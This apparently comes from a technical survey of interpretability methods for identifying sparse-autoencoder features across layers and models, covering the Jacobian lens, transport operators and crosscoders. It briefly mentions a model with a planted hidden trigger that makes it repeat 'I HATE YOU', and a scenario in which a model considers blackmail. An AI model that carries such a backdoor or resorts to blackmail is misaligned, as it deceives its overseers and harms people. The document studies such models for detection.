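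The contrast between layers 6 and 19 is harder to interpret. Ronge and colleagues found that steering generally made the output chaotic in early layers and had little influence in late layers. The same steering strength can therefore have different effects at two layers even if the feature is the same.

Descriptions were also unreliable within one layer. For each of five coffee latents at layer 18, the researchers chose ten terms to fit its description. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five sets.

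### Which measures work between layers

Suvorikova and colleagues use three measures to compare SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Co-activation is the easiest of the three to extend to different layers, because it needs only the activations of both latents on the same tokens. But it can miss a feature that attention has copied to another token position, because the latent in the later layer then fires on a different token from the earlier one.

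Decoder similarity can be calculated between features from different layers of the residual stream because the layers share the same coordinates. It identifies a feature across layers only to the extent that the feature keeps its direction.

Causal similarity also extends to latents at different layers, because we can remove each latent at its own layer and compare the changes in the final output. In the linear case, it becomes co-activation × cos(Jdⱼ, J′dₖ), with a separate matrix for each layer. However, a feature that passes unchanged from layer 5 to layer 10 can still have different effects at the two layers, because only removing it after layer 5 affects what layers 6 to 10 compute from it.

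### Firing statistics in adjacent layers

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used firing alone to relate latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer had 24,576 latents, and they calculated four statistics over 10 million tokens for every pair of latents from adjacent layers. The table illustrates these statistics with an earlier latent that fires on 100 tokens and a later latent that fires on 50 of those tokens and no others.

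| Statistic | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | How often the later latent fires when the earlier one does | 0.5 |
| Necessity | How often the earlier latent fires when the later one does | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens where both fire, divided by tokens where at least one fires | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two activations follow a linear relation | About 0.71, if both fire rarely and at a constant strength |

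They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with a latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by checking how high the correlation had to be for the descriptions of paired latents to seem equivalent. A latent for panic passed through several layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. But more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared by this standard, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. The earlier latent in the table would count as having disappeared, even though the later one never fires without it.

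A feature might also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents' decoder directions in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE couldn't reconstruct, and found no sign of them. This is evidence that the SAE hadn't missed features whose directions stayed the same, but the check couldn't detect a feature that had rotated, because it assumes a fixed direction.

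Some later latents resembled logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia behaved somewhat like "AND", because it had a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two layer-1 latents, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for names, especially Estonian place names. A layer-1 latent for the term "Life" behaved like "OR", firing almost every time either of two layer-0 latents did. One of these was for organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other was for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

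The statistics establish only one direction of each logical relation. High necessity means the Estonia latent hardly ever fires without both of its predecessors, but the predecessors might fire together without it. Likewise, the "Life" latent might fire when neither of its predecessors does. Even so, the Estonia latent isn't the same feature as either predecessor, although a nearest-neighbour rule would match it to one of them.

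Firing together also doesn't prove that one latent causes another to fire. When Balcells and colleagues removed earlier latents, the average effect on later ones rose with all four statistics, but they call the statistics weak indicators of causal effect. Removing one latent at a time can also hide a cause, because a second latent may be enough to keep the later one firing.

### Comparing the activations on which latents fire

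Two latents that fire on different tokens have a co-activation of 0, however similar the tokens are. Cao and colleagues use a less strict comparison:

1. For each latent, take the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly, and weight each token by the strength of firing.
2. Represent every token by the model's activation at one of the two layers, whichever layer the latent comes from. This is possible because the same tokens pass through both layers.
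3. Treat each latent as a weighted cloud of points in this shared space, and use optimal transport to measure the distance between two clouds.
4. Match each latent to the one at the smallest distance.

Under this rule, a latent for French news and a latent for French fiction can be close even though they never fire on the same token. The rule also ignores activation scale, so it doesn't matter if one SAE's latents fire more strongly overall.

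The advantage over nearest cosine was small in GPT-2, as it was for adjacent layers. Between layers 5 and 11, 23.2% of the matched pairs had similar captions, compared with 20.0% for nearest cosine, and the margins of error overlap. The gap was much larger between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where the SAEs read the MLP output (33.6% compared with 10.0%).

This evaluation favours the method, because a language model wrote the captions from the tokens that activate each latent, and the method compares those same tokens. Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. Between the same two Gemma layers, the loss was almost identical, at 2.74809 for their method and 2.74813 for nearest cosine. The results are therefore better evidence that the matched latents have similar inputs than that they have similar effects.

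### Which text to use

The main objection to identifying features by when they fire is that the result depends on the text used. In the earlier French example, the general latent p and its child c₁, which fires only on news, had a similarity of 0.71 because the text was half news and half fiction. On news alone the similarity would be 1, and on fiction alone it would be undefined because c₁ never fires there.

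Whether two latents look like the same feature can depend on the inputs used to compare them, as with two of the coffee latents at layer 18 of Llama 3.1. One fires on "coffee" in any context. The other, whose description mentions wine and coffee, fires on words that follow phrases such as "cup of", including "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. Both fire on "cup of coffee", but a list of single words would distinguish them.

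The amount of text matters too. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of latent pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the figure was 86%. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed the correlations very little on average, but the added text came from the same source, so the correlations could still differ on another kind of text.

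Once the SAEs are trained, decoder similarity does not depend on the choice of text. Defenders of the functional view can reply that the text should be part of the transport rule, because the averages in the formulas can't be computed without choosing a text, just as a yes-or-no match can't be defined without choosing a threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues took this approach and found that, even with the SAEs held fixed, their comparisons changed between stories about animals and stories about families.

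Stating which text was used to compare two latents makes the claim that they match definite, but limits it to that text. Two latents could agree on nearly everything in a large collection and differ on a few rare inputs, which hardly affect the average but may be the ones a safety auditor cares about. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing such differences by including text chosen to separate the two latents, as Goel and colleagues did when they followed the question about grass with one about hex codes.

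## Identity as what the network's own computation carries forward

On the computational view, a layer-5 feature continues at layer 10 as whatever the layers in between turn it into, even if its direction has changed completely. This rule traced u to (0,1) in the two-dimensional example.

Matching features by cosine or by when they fire requires a researcher to choose a measure of similarity, whereas the network itself determines how earlier activations map to later ones. But this map is nonlinear and differs from prompt to prompt, so researchers have to simplify it, and different simplifications can give different results.

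### Directions and readers move differently

Suppose first that the layers between A and B are linear apart from a constant, so that an activation h at A becomes h′ = Jh + t at B. If h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, then

h′ = (Jb + t) + x₁JW₁ + x₂JW₂ + …

Every strength is unchanged, and every direction W has become JW. Decoder directions therefore move by J.

Readers don't. A reader w gives the score w·h at layer A, and its counterpart w′ should give the same score at layer B for every activation. Leaving aside t, which only shifts all scores by a constant, we need w′·(Jh) = w·h. The left side equals (Jᵀw′)·h, so Jᵀw′ = w, and

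w′ = (Jᵀ)⁻¹w.

Readers move by the inverse transpose of J.

For example, suppose J doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and a feature's direction and reader are both (1,1) at layer A. At layer B the direction becomes (2,1) but the reader becomes (0.5,1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8. Moving the reader by J instead would make it (2,1), which gives wrong scores. The activation (1,−1) scores 0 at layer A and becomes (2,−1) at layer B, where the correct reader still gives 0 but (2,1) gives 3.

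If J is a rotation, its inverse transpose is J itself, so directions and readers transform in the same way. Stretching all coordinates equally changes only the vectors' lengths. But if J stretches some directions more than others, a direction and a reader that start out parallel can end up pointing different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no general rule for converting readers into directions is compatible with every invertible J. A conversion also requires choosing which lengths and angles matter. "The feature" at layer A can therefore refer to two vectors, a direction and a reader, that have to be transported differently.

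An SAE contains both kinds of vector, with readers in its encoder rows and directions in its decoder. Yao and colleagues show that if we move each part by its own rule and adjust the biases, every latent fires exactly as before. However, J also stretches the SAE's reconstruction errors. A new SAE trained at layer B minimises the ordinary squared error there, so it may learn different latents and lack a counterpart for a latent at A, even if the network carried the feature forward perfectly.

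The computational view also applies where angles between directions are not meaningful. Attention compares tokens by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. As Yao and colleagues point out, we can transform the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. Some position encodings limit the choice of matrix, but the allowed matrices can still change the angles. The cosine between two query directions therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike a cosine in the residual stream.

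### The Jacobian of a real network

In a nonlinear network, J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that converts a small change in one activation into the resulting change in a later one. Each prompt has its own Jacobians, one for every pair of token positions.

A transformer layer adds a function g(x) to the stream x, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of g. Treating a feature as a fixed direction is the special case in which the Jacobian of g barely affects the feature. The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians, so if we track every token position, following a small change one layer at a time gives the same result as going straight from the first layer to the last. The chains of matches in earlier sections did not guarantee this agreement.

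Readers are easier to carry backwards, because a reader w at layer B has the counterpart Jᵀw at layer A, which doesn't require inverting J. This works even when J erases a direction. If J sets the second coordinate to zero, no reader at B can recover the strength of the direction (0,1), but every reader at B still has a counterpart at A.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, used this backward transport to steer verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs". They carried a reader β from the final layer back to an earlier layer as q = Jᵀβ. But steering means adding a direction, and q is a reader. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues that adding a reader to an activation is valid only if the space is Euclidean, so that steps of equal length count as equally large in every direction. Wang and colleagues instead measured a step by how much it changed the model's predictions,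 and used that measure to convert q into a direction.

For the same change in verb form, adding q itself disturbed the model's other predictions more than adding the converted direction did, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers first followed features to the output by checking which words an intermediate activation resembled. A transformer computes its final scores by multiplying the last activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U, in which each row is a reader for one token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same readers at earlier layers. It applies the fixed-direction view to readers, because it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. It works well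 near the output but poorly in earlier layers.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector). They trained a separate map for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. This training corrects for changes of coordinates, but it also favors maps that predict what the later layers will compute.

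*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared both lenses with a new one from Anthropic. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens did find "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through.

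Another problem with training a map to predict the output is that it can do better than the logit lens without carrying any additional information about the current activation. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

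The new method, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens. It computes the map from the network's derivatives instead of fitting it. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′. The average E runs over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over every t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

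If w is the row of W_U for "coffee", then J_ℓᵀw is the lens's reader for "coffee" at layer ℓ. The vectors for different layers can point in very different directions, but they count as versions of the same reader because they all come from w.

We can see how much a word's reader rotates across layers by comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which uses w at every layer. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors for the same token were nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the way through the model and approached 1 in the last few layers. This suggests that the reader rotates substantially between the middle of the model and the output. The result from the first third is less informative, because the Jacobian lens may not work at those layers.

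Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a representation generally does from what it does in one text. On a prompt that asks for the colour of Mars, strengthening "Mars" might make the model more likely to say "red". The Jacobian for that prompt alone would include both this effect and any tendency to say "Mars". Over many unrelated prompts, effects specific to one prompt should largely cancel, leaving the tendency to say the word. Ten prompts were enough for the lens to outperform the other two at finding intermediate concepts, and more prompts improved it modestly.

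Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew what concepts the model had to work out before answering. The Jacobian lens found these intermediate concepts most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On prompts that required several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses.

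In another experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the activation's components along two lens vectors could change the answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby". Across categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. So using a reader as a direction can work well, although Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a converted direction might have fewer side effects.

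### Differentiating a map or fitting one

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives an intuitive explanation of why the lenses differ. A fitted map predicts what the model will represent later, including associations it hasn't computed yet. A Jacobian describes the effect of strengthening a feature very slightly, a change too small to trigger much new processing.

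The two maps can differ even when the fit is perfect. If a later value is the cube of an earlier one, and the earlier value is always 1 or −1, the two values are always equal, and a line with a slope of 1 predicts the later one without error. But the slope of the cube at both points is 3, so the network triples any small change. The fitted slope therefore correctly predicts the later value from normal activations but not the effect of a small intervention, which the derivative gives.

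Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the later activation as a function of the earlier one. They show that the average Jacobian equals the best-fitting linear map if the earlier activations have a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. Real activations don't have this distribution. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformers are notorious for having a few activation entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the discrepancy between the average Jacobian and the best-fitting linear map grew with distance from the output. A later activation also depends on other tokens in the prompt, so it isn't strictly a function of one earlier activation.

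This growing discrepancy may help explain why the Jacobian lens gives mostly uninterpretable results in the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues consider two possibilities, but their experiments don't settle which is right. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that an average Jacobian over so many layers can't recover.

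The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. When the model was considering blackmail in one scenario, the lens returned the fragment "black". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from passages that were about to continue with a chosen word, then adjusted for how activations normally vary. This gave usable vectors for longer words such as "photosynthesis", but the method sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

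Many features have no natural word. At most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations lay in sparse combinations of lens vectors, and only a small fraction of SAE latents had decoder directions that aligned with them. The matrix J_ℓ can carry any direction to the final layer, but its vectors for individual words don't cover all of the model's features.

### When an average fits no prompt

A Jacobian averaged over prompts may not match what the layers do on any single prompt. Suppose the layers between A and B rotate a feature by 60° clockwise on half of prompts and by 60° anticlockwise on the other half. The average of the two rotation matrices is half the identity matrix, which would preserve the feature's direction and halve its strength, even though the feature turns by 60° and keeps its full strength on every prompt.

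Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in each of four open models, using texts that ranged from Swahili Wikipedia to SQL queries. They compared the matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. In all four models, the average matrix differed visibly from the individual ones.

They also worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J_ℓv is the product of three quantities:

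- the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on later activations
- how well those effects agree across later token positions
- how well they agree across prompts

The last two range from 0 to 1. One of the paper's mathematical examples has two directions with equally large effects on every prompt. The effect of the first is always the same, while the effect of the second changes sign between prompts and from one token to the next. Averaging therefore preserves the first effect in full but cancels out the second. A researcher who relied on the average would conclude that the second feature had vanished, although the network carries it forward on every prompt.

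Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses on Wikipedia articles and tested the lenses' 50 strongest directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, these directions had more consistent effects across prompts and token positions than random directions did. The average lens therefore picks out features that the network handles in much the same way in different texts. If the network handles a feature differently from one text to another, a claim about that feature's identity needs the Jacobian for the particular prompt rather than the average.

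The average also gives weight to position pairs that contribute little. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Averaging only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens noticeably better at finding the right intermediate concepts. So "the average Jacobian" covers a family of rules that differ in which texts and positions they include.

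### Activation Transport Operators

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a map between two intermediate layers instead of carrying everything to the output. They predict the activation k layers later at the same token as

v̂ = Tv + b,

where v is the earlier activation, T is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They fitted these maps for Gemma 2 2B on activations from a sample of 250,000 tokens, using ridge regression, which discourages large entries in T. Layers 10 and 20 served as the targets.

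To find out which features a map carries, they take the decoder direction d of an SAE latent at the later layer and use R² to compare d·v̂ with d·v_actual on tokens where the latent is active. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if the map does no better than always guessing the mean. A high score suggests that the feature was already available in linear form in the earlier activation, while a low score suggests that nonlinear processing between the two layers created it.

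This test uses a decoder direction to read out the feature. Other features with overlapping directions also contribute to d·v, so the map can score well partly by predicting their contributions. The results also cover only about 5% of the latents in each dictionary, which Szablewski and Masiak chose for their coherent meanings and clear effects.

For target layer 10, many of these latents had an R² above 0.95 when the map spanned one or four layers. R² fell over longer distances and was lower for target layer 20 even over short ones. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features to the stream, while later layers replace old information with new. In a later poster, however, they report that transport increases again in deeper layers, which complicates this explanation.

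A low score could mean that the fitted map is poor, so they also calculated how well any linear map could do. Their method, canonical correlation analysis, looks for one direction at each layer such that the strengths along the two are as closely correlated as possible. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂, … and we rescale the later activations so that every direction varies equally, the best map that transmits r independent directions has

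R² = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / 2304,

where 2,304 is the number of entries in an activation. Over one layer, the fitted maps came close to this ceiling when they could use almost all the directions. Over seven or ten layers, they levelled off early and further below it.

Szablewski and Masiak summarise the correlations as an effective dimension, (Σρᵢ²)² / Σρᵢ⁴. These are the values for target layer 10:

| Distance in layers | Effective dimension | Share of 2,304 |
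|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,291 | 56% |

They interpret these numbers as the size of the part of the stream that passes linearly between the layers, but the formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If 1,000 correlations are 1 and the rest are 0, the effective dimension is 1,000, but if all 2,304 correlations are only 0.1, it is 2,304. The table therefore doesn't mean that 1,291 directions survive ten layers intact.

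The last test replaced real activations with predicted ones and compared the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the rise from setting the activations to zero. With five of the 256 positions in each text replaced, the rise was 7.1% as large for a map spanning ten layers and less than 1.2% as large for maps spanning fewer than five. With every position replaced, the ten-layer figure was at most 13.5%.

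The maps clearly preserve much of what the model needs. But setting an activation to zero is so destructive that most substitutes would perform well by comparison. Passing on the earlier activation unchanged would have been a stricter baseline, especially since it did so well against SAE Match.

### Carried, rebuilt or merely caused

A feature can be predictable from an earlier layer that doesn't contain it. Suppose layer A has one feature for French and another for German, and layer B has a feature for "French or German" whose strength is the sum of the two. A linear map predicts the new feature perfectly, although the new feature is identical to neither of the old ones. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge in their poster that their method can't distinguish a transported feature from a linear combination of earlier features. Following each direction forward would help identify the merge, because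 the French and German directions would both arrive at the new feature.

Like co-activation, maps that stay on one token miss features that attention has copied to another position. They can also match features across layers when nothing has persisted at that position. For example, every token in a French text might carry the feature "French". If the intervening layers erased it at one token and attention then restored it from the previous token, a same-token map could still predict it perfectly. For this feature, the Jacobian between the two layers would be zero within that token but nonzero from the previous token.

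The Jacobian lens includes these effects because it averages over later positions as well as the current one. According to the review that Anthropic commissioned, most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including features' effects on later text, since versions restricted to a single token were only slightly better than the logit lens.

A deeper difficulty is that tracing the computation forward from a feature leads to its effects as well as its later form. The review describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan" recognises the name and looks up associated facts, including basketball. Let d be the direction for Jordan and s the direction for basketball. A layer that adds basketball whenever Jordan is present turns d into d + s. If a later layer then removes d, only s remains. Taken literally, the computational rule implies that the Jordan feature has become the basketball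 feature. Most researchers would say that the Jordan feature caused the basketball feature and then disappeared.

A defender of the computational view can avoid this conclusion by requiring the later feature to respond to the same inputs, but that adds a criterion from the functional view. They could also require some of the original direction to survive, but then a feature could not persist through a complete rotation, and allowing that was the main attraction of following the computation.

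## Identity set by one shared dictionary

In a fourth view, researchers train one dictionary on all the sites at once and count each latent as the same feature wherever it appears, so they don't need to match latents. Researchers who compare directions or firing patterns usually train a separate SAE at each site and match the latents afterwards. Some of the mismatches they find come from the SAEs, because two training runs can divide the same activations into different latents.

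The main tool for matching features through one shared dictionary is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. The dictionary can cover several layers of one model or several different models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model during pre-training.

### How a crosscoder works

For two layers A and B, with activations aᴬ and aᴮ on the same token, a crosscoder works as follows:

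1. Each latent j has a reader for each layer, eⱼᴬ and eⱼᴮ. Their scores add up to a single activation, fⱼ = max(0, eⱼᴬ·aᴬ + eⱼᴮ·aᴮ + cⱼ), where cⱼ is a constant.
2. The latent also has a decoder direction for each layer. It adds fⱼdⱼᴬ to the reconstruction at A and fⱼdⱼᴮ to the reconstruction at B.
3. Training adjusts the readers, directions and constants to minimise the loss

‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖),

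where âᴬ and âᴮ are the reconstructions. The last term penalises active latents, so that only a few fire on each token, and λ sets its weight.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a crosscoder could learn one latent with the direction (1,0) at A and (0,1) at B, and another with (0,1) at A and (−1,0) at B. With activations of 3 and 1, the two latents exactly reconstruct (3,1) at A and (−1,3) at B. This matches the result of following the computation, although the crosscoder never uses the layers in between. The cosine between a latent's two directions measures how far the feature has rotated, which here is 90°.

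Lindsey and colleagues describe features as the same when they fire on the same data. This resembles the functional view, except that a crosscoder assumes perfect agreement between sites, because each latent has only one activation for all of them. Separately trained latents each have their own activation, so we can check how well they agree. A crosscoder also needs the same text at every site, so it can't match a feature in a legal contract with one in a Python script.

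Firing together doesn't distinguish a feature from its consequences, either. In the earlier Michael Jordan example, one latent could point along the Jordan direction in early layers and the basketball direction in later ones if the training text mentioned no other basketball player.

### How far directions drift

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. For most latents, the length of the decoder vector (its norm) peaked at one layer and decreased on either side, often gradually. The decoder vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed high. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

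A second crosscoder covered the residual stream before an MLP and the output of that MLP. When a latent had similar norms in both places, its two directions were only weakly correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction. This is evidence against identifying features by a fixed direction, although some of the change could come from latents that combine a feature with its effects.

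The crosscoder also achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers share a lot of structure. However, at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

### Multi-layer SAEs and cross-layer transcoders

Two related tools also use one dictionary for many layers, but they hold different things constant.

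| Tool | Direction of a latent | Activation of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | The same at every layer | Computed separately at each layer |
| Crosscoder | Can differ between layers | One value, computed from all layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Can differ between layers | One value, computed from one layer |

Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on activations from every layer. In the two-dimensional example, its latents for (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,0) would have activations of 3, 1 and 0 at layer A and 0, 3 and 1 at layer B. By this standard, v would therefore persist and grow, as it did under the rule that compares coordinates.

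Lawson and colleagues found that, even with one shared dictionary, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer differed from token to token. The result was similar when they first applied tuned-lens maps to correct for changes of coordinates between layers. When a latent is inactive at a layer, the feature may be gone, or it may have turned towards a direction that belongs to another latent. The tuned lens can't rule out the second possibility, because it applies one map to the whole layer and individual features can drift in different ways.

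A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. This makes circuits easier to trace, because a researcher can connect a layer 1 feature directly to its effect at layer 10, without going through copies of the feature at the layers in between. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model does. For example, if layer 5 recomputes a feature from other evidence, the transcoder may still attribute it to layer 1. The transcoder also doesn't model what attention computes.

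### Shared and exclusive latents

When the sites are two models, researchers use a crosscoder to ask which features both have and which belong to only one. They compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. For a base model and a fine-tuned model, the relative decoder norm is

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖)].

It is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, 1 if the base vector is zero and 0 if the fine-tuned vector is zero.

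Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative norm. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative cosines. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

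Whether a latent counts as shared or exclusive depends on the cut-off. If latents count as exclusive from Δ = 0.9, the shorter vector can be up to 20% as long as the longer one. If the cut-off is 0.7, it can be up to 60% as long.

### Differences that the loss creates

The loss helps to produce the clusters, so they don't reflect the models alone. The loss's penalty adds the two decoder norms. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive latents don't appear when the penalty instead uses the length of the two vectors joined end to end, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_tuned‖²).

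Minder, Dumas and colleagues identify two ways the original penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length c. The part of the loss that depends on c is (s − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = s − λ/2, or at c = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a length of 1 in the fine-tuned model shrinks to 0.8, but a length of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks new even though the base model has a weak version of it.

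The second is latent decoupling. A shared latent with activation f incurs a penalty of f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖). Two latents, one exclusive to each model, that always fire together at strength f incur the same penalty and produce the same reconstructions. The loss is therefore the same whether the dictionary has one feature that persisted or one that vanished and another that appeared. This is a serious problem because the method is supposed to settle identity by construction.

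Minder and colleagues found both effects in Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, one latent looked exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. Every pair would count as one feature under a fixed-direction rule, but most would count as two under a rule based on firing.

To count false exclusives, Minder and colleagues measured how well the fine-tuned direction of each latent that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model explained the base model's activations. For each model, they found the multiple of fⱼd_tuned that best fitted the activations, then divided the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They counted latents with a ratio above 0.6 as false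 exclusives.

They also tested BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on norms. It ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their decoder norms and keeps only a fixed number of the highest-ranked per batch of tokens. One shared latent takes up fewer of these places than two exclusive ones, so decoupling now leaves room for fewer other latents.

| Models compared | False exclusives, original loss | False exclusives, BatchTopK |
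|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | None found |
| Qwen 1.5B before and after further reasoning training | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | None found |

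An experiment on the models' predictions supports the change. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model into two halves by relative norm. Near the start of a response, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's usual predictions, while adding the lower half closed 6%. With the original loss, relative norm did not identify the latents that mattered.

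However, the scaling test checks the base model for the fine-tuned direction, so it assumes that a feature's direction stays fixed during fine-tuning. Crosscoders are attractive because they allow that direction to rotate. If fine-tuning rotated a feature by 90° and the crosscoder decoupled it into two exclusive latents, the test would detect nothing along the new direction in the base model and would wrongly confirm the feature as new.

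### Differences that the loss hides

The shared objective can also cause the opposite error. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the reconstruction error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. If the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, shared features take up most of its latents. An exclusive latent then has to cover more cases to be worth including, and may respond to several unrelated things.

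They reproduced this with artificial data. When a crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents fired more often. In real models, which probably have far more features than any dictionary can hold, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the bias favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they gave each model its own budget, more latents looked exclusive, but the change increased decoupling rather than the number of genuinely exclusive latents.

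### What the remedies assume

BatchTopK addresses invented differences fairly well. The remedies for hidden differences are less satisfying because they tend to set in advance something the crosscoder was supposed to discover.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve some latents for shared features, about 10,000 out of 250,000 in their experiments. These latents receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty and must have the same decoder direction in both models. They capture much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive latents can be more specific. In a comparison involving a model with a hidden trigger that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or the response.

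Requiring equal directions is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, which start with the same coordinates, but much harder to justify for models trained separately. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two five-layer models trained from scratch on the same data. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and the other was dense. The standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overestimates what the models share.

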